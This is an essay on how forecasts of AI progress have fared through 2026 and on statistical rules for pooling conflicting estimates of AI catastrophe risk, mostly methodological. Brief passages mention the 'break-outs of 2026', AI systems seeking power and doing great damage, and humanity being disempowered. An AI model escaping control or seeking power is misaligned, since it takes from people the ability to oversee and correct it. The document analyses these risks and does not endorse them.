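| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
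| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

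Todd expected more progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast was even further off than his.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics had given a similar event twice the probability that the worried participants had, so worry about AI did not help people foresee it.

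Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had already argued for rapid progress, so his sample may favor people who agreed with him. He does include his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He also says most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

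The forecasts in Todd's table also tested much the same thing, which was whether progress would continue at the faster pace it had reached in 2024. Nobody knew the answer in early 2025. Todd often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Anyone who extended the faster trend would have looked like an excellent forecaster over these 18 months, but would have had no warning if it had stopped.

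### How worried forecasters did in 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter. The group was unusually worried about AI, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

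The forecasters predicted technical progress well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on three of the other four benchmarks. The exception was a test of hacking skills, on which they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

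Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, which is close to good calibration, but only 58% did on revenue. People who judge the technology well can therefore be overconfident about its commercial effects, even when forecasting only a year ahead.

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI did not compare the worried respondents with the rest, so the survey cannot show that worry makes people better forecasters.

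### Predictions by prominent people

Most public statements about AI are too vague to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some that are specific enough. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast of Olympiad gold had come true. The site looks for the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair measure of how often people are right about AI. The table adds some claims from other sources, including two by sceptics.

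| Person | Prediction | Result | View of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year | None worth worrying about |
| Gary Marcus | A forecast of great AI advances in mathematics was "pure fantasy" | Wrong by autumn 2026 | Doubts that AI will kill everyone |
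| Elon Musk | AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei | AI would write 90% of code by 2025 | Wrong | 10–25% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors | The rate of progress in *AI 2027* | About two thirds to three quarters as fast at first | Kokotajlo said 70% in 2023 |

LeCun gave the example of the table in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument against language models. If each word a model writes has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 1,000 words would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, but newer models check their work and correct it. LeCun's broader claim, that language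 models are the wrong route to human-level AI, has no deadline and could still be right.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the forecast that Marcus dismissed. Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics.

Safety advocates have also predicted things too early. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI capabilities able to cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars of damage would arrive in 2025. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "likely false" for lack of strong evidence. But Brundage was predicting capabilities, which can exist without anyone using them. In 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Under its 2023 rules, a high rating could mean that a model would give someone with only basic training real help in making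 such a weapon. A grader who relied on OpenAI's rating might have marked Brundage's prediction true.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes an expectation that failed more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, in which case AI might have been completing eight-hour software tasks half of the time by August. It was not, and he estimated that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Todd scored forecasts a little over a year later and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, though someone scoring them in August 2025 might have concluded that worried people expect too much too soon.

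*AI 2027* is easier to score because it includes figures for particular dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and an early look at more data in July raised this to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but Todd also rates the scenario as one of the more accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

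Yudkowsky and Soares, two other well-known pessimists, have avoided the test. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they point out that superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance, and say that they themselves do not know when superintelligence will arrive. This may be honest, but it means nobody can use their record on dates to judge their near-certainty about what would follow.

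### The revisions of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

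Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She has a good short-term forecasting record, having come third of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI scored.

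Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put the chance of acceleration on this scale below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues admit that their model was wrong and that they do not yet know why. Several simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their work may contain mistakes, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

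It was also the group's third move towards earlier dates that year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasters who use all available evidence should be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, so this run may mean that the group had been reacting too slowly. It is weak evidence, because three moves would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The group had also moved towards later dates before 2026. A note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

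According to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Such forecasts show how people interpret new evidence, but they will count as successes only if the predicted systems arrive.

Forecasters with good records disagree about whether AI that improves AI will cause a sudden leap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues the sceptical side. Noah Smith, who published the essay, credits Naam with foreseeing the solar and battery revolutions long before they were widely understood. A layperson who relied on track records would therefore have to decide whether forecasting solar power or forecasting AI benchmarks is better preparation for this question.

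### From capabilities to catastrophe

The scored forecasts mostly bear on the first of Carlsmith's six steps, that people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at key tasks. If that step became certain and nothing else changed, his original estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but correcting for that would not close the gap either, since their median rose to only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

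Deferring to the group with the best record of forecasting AI capabilities would not settle how likely catastrophe is, either. In Todd's review that group is company leaders, and people who run important AI companies disagree about the risk as much as anyone. Amodei puts it at 10% to 25% and Jensen Huang at 0%.

People who took AI seriously early deserve some credit. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews warned in *Vox* that effective altruists were wasting their efforts on speculative AI risk. According to a summary of Matthews's *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. But he adds that these people shared a willingness to believe that AI could be enormously important, not a particular forecast. Someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would transform world politics was right about that, whether or not they also predicted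 a nuclear war by 1970.

There is much less evidence for judging forecasts about alignment. The break-outs of 2026 are some evidence for Carlsmith's theory, but they leave open whether developers will learn from such failures.

Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about who is right. A 2022 forecast of a steady 10% risk of extinction per decade implies about a 96% chance of surviving the next four years, so survival over that period is only 1.04 times as likely under a forecast of zero risk. The evidence is even weaker if the danger begins only when superhuman systems exist.

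### Forecasts due by 2030

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Some will reveal little about which group was more accurate, because the two groups gave similar forecasts. For example, superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1. Company leaders have made bolder claims. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

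These questions are about capabilities, but how fast AI progresses once it does most AI research also matters for catastrophe, because slower progress gives developers and governments longer to notice a problem and respond. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that share approaches 100% and progress does not speed up dramatically, people who expect bottlenecks will have been right. A dramatic speedup would strengthen the case of those who expect too little time to respond.

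The tournament will also record how many people in rich countries are working in 2030 and how much of the American economy is software and information services. Those figures will test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that society changes slowly even when the technology changes quickly.

For alignment, the most useful questions with known outcomes would be about how AI systems behave and how developers respond. The adversarial collaboration asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive system after it sought power, so the answer depends on both. The expert panel's question about restrictions on releasing new AI systems is relevant to how governments respond. Experts and superforecasters gave the same median forecast, so the outcome will not show which group predicts better. It could still show which individuals do, and the Forecasting Research Institute could then check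 whether people who are good at predicting governments' responses give higher or lower estimates of catastrophe.

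## How to combine estimates that conflict

No group has a good enough record for a layperson to adopt its estimate of AI risk and ignore everyone else's. Someone who respects several people with different estimates can instead pool them, combining their probabilities into one by a stated rule. Statisticians had already proposed many such rules by 1986, when *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek) reviewed them with a classification and an annotated bibliography.

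Averaging estimates is meaningful only if they cover the same outcome and time period. For example, the average of Hubinger's ten-year estimate of extinction and Carlsmith's estimate of disempowerment by 2070 is not the probability of any particular event.

### The main rules

The simplest rules are the median and the ordinary average, called the arithmetic mean. For *n* probabilities, the arithmetic mean is

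p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. It requires converting each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back to a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o / (1 + o)

Estimates of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1/9. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 5.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that the most natural way to think of the geometric rule is as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, 0.01% is about as far from 0.1% as 1% is from 10%.

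Each rule also has a weighted version, in which some people count for more than others. If the weights *w* add up to 1, the weighted arithmetic mean is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, and the weighted geometric mean of odds is o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ. The weighted median is the first estimate, counting up from the lowest, at which the weights so far add up to more than half of the total.

### Five invented estimates

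Suppose five people put the risk at 0.01%, 0.4%, 5%, 15% and 95%. Real estimates differ by at least as much.

| Invented estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.4%, 5%, 15%, 95% | 23.1% | 5% | 3.6% |
| The same, but the lowest is 1% | 23.3% | 5% | 8.6% |
| The same, but the highest is 50% | 14.1% | 5% | 2.0% |
| The same, but the lowest is one in a billion | 23.1% | 5% | 0.4% |

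The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried person, who supplies 19 of its 23 percentage points. If the least worried person multiplied their estimate by a hundred, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would more than double, because it responds to large changes in odds at either end of the scale.

The median stays at 5% throughout because it depends only on the middle person's estimate and on how many people are on each side. If that person's estimate fell to 1%, the median would fall to 1%, while the arithmetic mean would fall by less than one percentage point.

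With the geometric mean, one answer of 0%, such as Jensen Huang's, makes the pooled estimate 0% however worried everyone else is. If someone else answers 100%, the formula has no result. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to replace the zeros with small numbers. As the last row of the table shows, replacing a zero with one in a billion gives a pooled estimate about a tenth as high as replacing it with 0.01%, yet nobody has the experience to tell those two risks apart. As Ord and colleagues argued, people who give an estimate of one in a billion seldom allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, so the geometric mean can give the most influence to a number that deserves little trust.

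### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) identifies when each pooling rule gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two meanings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%.

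A layperson may think that one of two experts understands AI correctly but not know which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for this kind of case. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and someone has no idea which to trust, the essay recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, and calls the geometric answer of 3.2% a bad one.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) favours the geometric mean when people share the same information but interpret it differently. One advantage of the geometric mean is that a panel gets the same answer whether its members pool their opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. The arithmetic mean lacks this property, which Genest, McConway and Schervish study in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

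| | Pool first, then add the evidence | Add the evidence, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 37% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 25% |

With the arithmetic mean, a chair could change the panel's answer by choosing whether to release the evidence before or after the estimates are averaged. A defender of this method can reply that the evidence also bears on which expert to trust. The more worried expert had thought such evidence more likely than the other expert did, so that expert's weight should rise from 50% to about 64%. With the new weights, updating each estimate on the evidence before averaging also gives 37%.

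### Separate evidence and the push to the extremes

Neither mean is right when people have different evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each start from a much lower probability and raise it to 90% because of private information. Their combined information should put the panel's probability above 90%, yet any average of their estimates is exactly 90%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that weighted averages in general do not behave as if they combine what the forecasters know. According to a result cited in *Support for geometric pooling*, when experts start from the same probability, an arithmetic mean that gives everyone some weight cannot in general match what an ideal reasoner would conclude from their reports.

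One remedy is to extremize the pooled forecast, or move it further from 50%. A simple method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a rule very similar to the geometric mean, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm.

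In the invented example, a power of 1.5 would cut the geometric mean from 3.6% to 0.7%. But that calculation treats 50% as the neutral point, so it takes every low estimate as evidence of safety. A person who says 5% may have started near zero and become alarmed. If two people have independent evidence and share a starting probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the correct rule as

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

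Suppose both people now say 5%. If they started at 50%, each has found reassuring evidence, and the pooled probability is 0.3%. If they started at 1%, each has found alarming evidence, and the pooled probability is 22%. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about this starting point, the probability of catastrophe before looking at the details. So a rule that works well on elections could move an estimate of AI risk in the wrong direction.

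Most participants in the AI dispute have read many of the same arguments, but lab staff have also seen unreleased systems. A pooled estimate needs little or no extremizing (moving it further from 50%) when the people in the pool know the same published work, but it may need more when several of them have separate inside knowledge.

### Weights earned on test questions

Equal weights are fair, but they may waste information about who is better at estimating. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers, which may be past measurements, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a range of values that they are 90% sure contains the answer. They get weight if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the answer, and more weight if those ranges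 are narrow. Experts who do badly enough get no weight.

The next table applies such weights to the same five invented people. The person who said 0.4% could be a superforecaster, and the one who said 15% could be an AI expert. In each of the last two rows, one person gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
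| Equal | 23.1% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Half on the person who said 0.4% | 14.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Half on the person who said 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 6.2% |

The median changes the most, from 5% to either 0.4% or 15%, depending on who did well in the test. The organiser's choice of questions could determine who does well. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on the early questions about AI but not overall, so an organiser who tested people on AI benchmarks would give more weight to the AI experts' higher estimates of risk. Performance weights are most useful when the test questions are very similar to the question being forecast, and no test question is very similar to one about human extinction.

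Giving people more weight on the subjects they know best can make the combined probabilities inconsistent. Suppose Ann gives 5% to extinction and 5% to disempowerment that people survive, for a total of 10%, while Bob gives 1% to each, for a total of 2%. A panel that used Ann's estimates for extinction and the total, but Bob's for disempowerment, would report 5% for extinction, 1% for disempowerment and 10% for the total, which should be 6%. Dietrich and List explain that to rule this out, an arithmetic mean has to use the same weights for every event.

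### Copied opinions

The pooled estimate also depends on whose estimates are included, so it can change a good deal even when nobody has learned anything about AI. If two friends of the person who said 15% repeat that estimate without having thought about it, the median of the seven estimates becomes 15% and the geometric mean becomes 5.5%. If two friends of the person who said 0.4% do so instead, the median becomes 0.4% and the geometric mean becomes 1.9%.

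As Goldman pointed out, people who would repeat a view whether or not it was true add no evidence for it, so a copied opinion should get almost no extra weight.

Opinions can also be linked even when people form them in isolation from one another, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?*. Two researchers who have never met may have read the same book or seen the same demonstration, and if it misled one of them, it probably misled the other. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a formal way to allow for such links, but anyone who applies it to AI risk has to estimate how strong the links are.

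The 241 language models in Kauk's study, whose median estimate was 10%, are an extreme case. They came from 33 developers, but the standard deviation of their answers was only a fifth of the AI researchers'. If the models were independent judges, the margin of error on their mean would be about 0.6 percentage points, far smaller than in any survey of people.

They are not independent, because developers train them on much of the same human writing. Kauk warns that their training material may even have included the survey question and its published answers. A standard formula shows how quickly such links reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two models have a correlation *r*, then *n* models provide as much information as this many independent ones:

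n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.1, the 241 models would be worth about ten independent judges. If it were 0.5, they would be worth two, and increasing their number to a million would not change that. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right answer.

Some of Kauk's results might suggest that the models do more than repeat human opinions. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models. Kauk says this would fit the idea that models are beginning to understand their own capabilities, but also that newer models may simply share more training material. Until researchers can separate these explanations, a person who already has the human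 surveys should give the models' estimates very little additional weight.

People in the AI dispute are less alike than language models are, but many of them share colleagues, reading and funders. A rough precaution is to count each group as one estimate. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, both for extinction by 2100, have an arithmetic mean of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1%. This keeps the larger group from having more influence just because of its size, but someone still has to decide what counts as a group. Splitting the AI experts into academics and lab staff would give them two estimates in the average instead of one.

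### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked what people should do when someone equally informed and capable reaches a different conclusion. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) retells a much-discussed example from 2007, in which David Christensen imagines five friends dividing a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and another, who is equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks that both should lose confidence and consider the two answers equally likely. He adds that neither may use the disputed calculation to explain the disagreement. The first friend can't say that the second must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, since that assumes the first friend's calculation is correct.

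Under Adam Elga's equal weight view, if I thought beforehand that my friend and I were equally likely to be right, then learning that we disagree should leave me 50% confident that I am right. Elga thinks it would be absurd to treat the disagreement itself as evidence that I am the better judge.

The friends should divide their confidence between $43 and $45, rather than conclude that everyone owes $44, which neither of them calculated. Taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities does this, and it is the correct method when one of two views is right and nobody knows which. If two equally good judges put the risk from AI at 1% and 95%, the mean is 48%. That number reflects uncertainty about which judge to believe and isn't evidence that the danger is moderate.

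Thomas Kelly objects that the evidence itself still counts. In a 2005 paper he argued that when two equally capable people disagree, their opinions may cancel out, leaving each with the evidence they had before. The friend who added up the bill correctly would then have good reason to stick to $43. Kelly later accepted that this is not always so simple and defended the "total evidence view", in which how far a person should move depends on how strong the original evidence is and how strongly the disagreement suggests a mistake. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Most people would conclude that something was wrong with the colleague and keep their own view.

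When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument, their median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 was 1%, compared with his original 5%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) says that he moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs. He had read some of their written arguments, which had not changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to trust their skill on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, these lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried.

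This is close to the total evidence view. It may be reasonable for someone who can judge the arguments, but it is less useful to a layperson, who can't easily tell whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters have read the evidence correctly.

### Whether these experts are equals

Philosophers usually call two people "epistemic peers" only if they have the same evidence and the same ability to assess it. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that such people may be hard to find outside philosophy papers. In the AI dispute, lab staff have seen systems that others haven't, superforecasters have better records on world events, and historians know more about how governments respond to danger. Hinton and LeCun are closer to being peers because they share a prize, a field and decades of evidence, but even they may differ in their ability to judge politics.

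Christensen's rule about setting aside the disputed reasoning is also hard to apply here. Someone who disagrees with a friend about a restaurant bill can set aside the disputed sum and still judge the friend by their record at arithmetic. But the worried and sceptical camps disagree about how much to trust theoretical arguments, how fast institutions can change, and which past events resemble the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who sets all of that aside has little left for deciding who is a good judge of AI risk.

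There is also a dispute about whether one body of evidence supports only one reasonable probability. The statistician Leonard Savage thought two reasonable people could have the same evidence and reach different probabilities. If he was right, Hinton could accept that LeCun has made no mistake and still keep a much higher estimate. The equal weight view has more force if only one answer is reasonable, because a disagreement then means somebody has made a mistake.

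A layperson who knows that the experts are unequal, but not which of them are better, has no reason to give either side more weight. Roughly equal weights can therefore be sensible even if no two people in the dispute are peers. Independent evidence about a person's reliability on part of the question should change the weights for that part.

### Pooling the steps or the answers

When people break the risk into steps, an analyst can combine their estimates for each step and multiply the results, or combine their final estimates. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, call the first method "premise-based". The two methods can give very different results from the same opinions.

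The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a median for each step as well as for the whole.

| Step | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 25% | 10% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power | 5% | 0.5% |
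| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the forecasters' median estimates for each step gives about 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The median at each step may come from a different person, so the product need not match what a typical forecaster believes.

Averaging conflicting estimates can give inconsistent results, depending on whether one averages the final probabilities or the probabilities of each step. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps. Carol gives each step 90%, for a total of 81%, and David gives each step 10%, for a total of 1%. The average of their totals is 41%, but averaging their estimates for each step gives 50% twice, which multiplies to 25%.

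The lower answer comes from keeping the weights equal at every step, which ignores the link between the steps. If the first step happens, Carol looks like the better guide, because she thought it nine times as likely as David did. Her estimate for the second step should then get nine times the weight of his. That makes the pooled probability of the second step 82%, and 50% of 82% is 41% again.

The same mistake can occur when combining estimates of risk over time. If one person expects a 50% risk per decade and another expects 0.1%, the average is about 25% per decade. Applying that figure to ten decades gives a 94% risk over the century. But converting each person's estimate to a risk for the whole century first gives 99.9% and 1%, which average about 50%. Each decade that humanity survives is evidence for the lower estimate, so the pooled risk per decade should fall over time.

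Pooling only the final answers can hide disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and Erin gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while Frank gives them 10% and 90%. Both arrive at 9%, although they disagree about each step. Dietrich and List call this kind of consensus "spurious". If Erin is an AI researcher, Frank is a historian, and each is right about the step in their own field, the probability of catastrophe is 81% if the first step falls in Erin's field and 1% if the second does.

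Pooling the estimates for each step is therefore better when different people know about different steps, and pooling final answers is better when each person's answers all depend on a single view of how AI will develop. An organiser can collect both. A large gap between the two results, like the one among the superforecasters, is a reason to ask people how their answers to the separate steps fit together.

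### What a decision needs

A government deciding on a safety measure may only need to know whether the risk is high enough for the measure to be worth its cost. If the measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk of a loss *L*, that threshold is

C / (f × L)

The table compares four possible thresholds with the results for the original five invented estimates.

| Act if the risk is above | Arithmetic mean (23.1%) | Median (5%) | Geometric mean of odds (3.6%) |
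|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act | Act | Act |
| 4% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 10% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 30% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The choice of rule makes no difference at a threshold of 1% or 30%. With two estimates, it wouldn't matter at a threshold of 50% either, since Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic and geometric means of any two estimates always fall on the same side of 50%. But the threshold for preventing a catastrophe is usually far below 50%, because the loss would be so large, and the rules give the most different results in that range.

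A minister who wants to minimise expected losses, and who thinks one of the five people is right but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean. Expected loss is the probability times the loss, so averaging the probabilities gives the same result as calculating the expected loss under each person's view and averaging those. With a threshold of 10%, the minister would act because of one very worried person, even though three of the five put the risk at 5% or less. If that person's estimate comes from a simple error, the money is probably wasted.

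A committee that votes on whether the risk is above a threshold is in effect using the median estimate, because a majority of five members puts the risk above the threshold exactly when the median is above it. Voting limits the influence of any one member with an extreme view, which makes it attractive for decisions that must be fair to everyone affected. But it also ignores how worried the minority is, so two members who say 15% and 95% have no more influence than two who both say 6%.

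Someone who can't justify any weights can use a range instead, but still has to choose its ends. The full range of the five invented estimates, 0.01% to 95%, contains every threshold in the table. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates narrows the range to 0.4% to 15%. That is enough to reject the measure with a 30% threshold, but it means ignoring two people, one of whom may be right.

The range of estimates also helps to show whether more research is worth funding. An average of 23% would justify a measure with a threshold of 10%, whether five people all say 23% or disagree widely. But if they disagree, and a year of research could show which of the five invented people was right, the measure would turn out to be unnecessary in three cases out of five. The research would be worth doing before an expensive measure, provided that a year's delay did not add too much to the risk.
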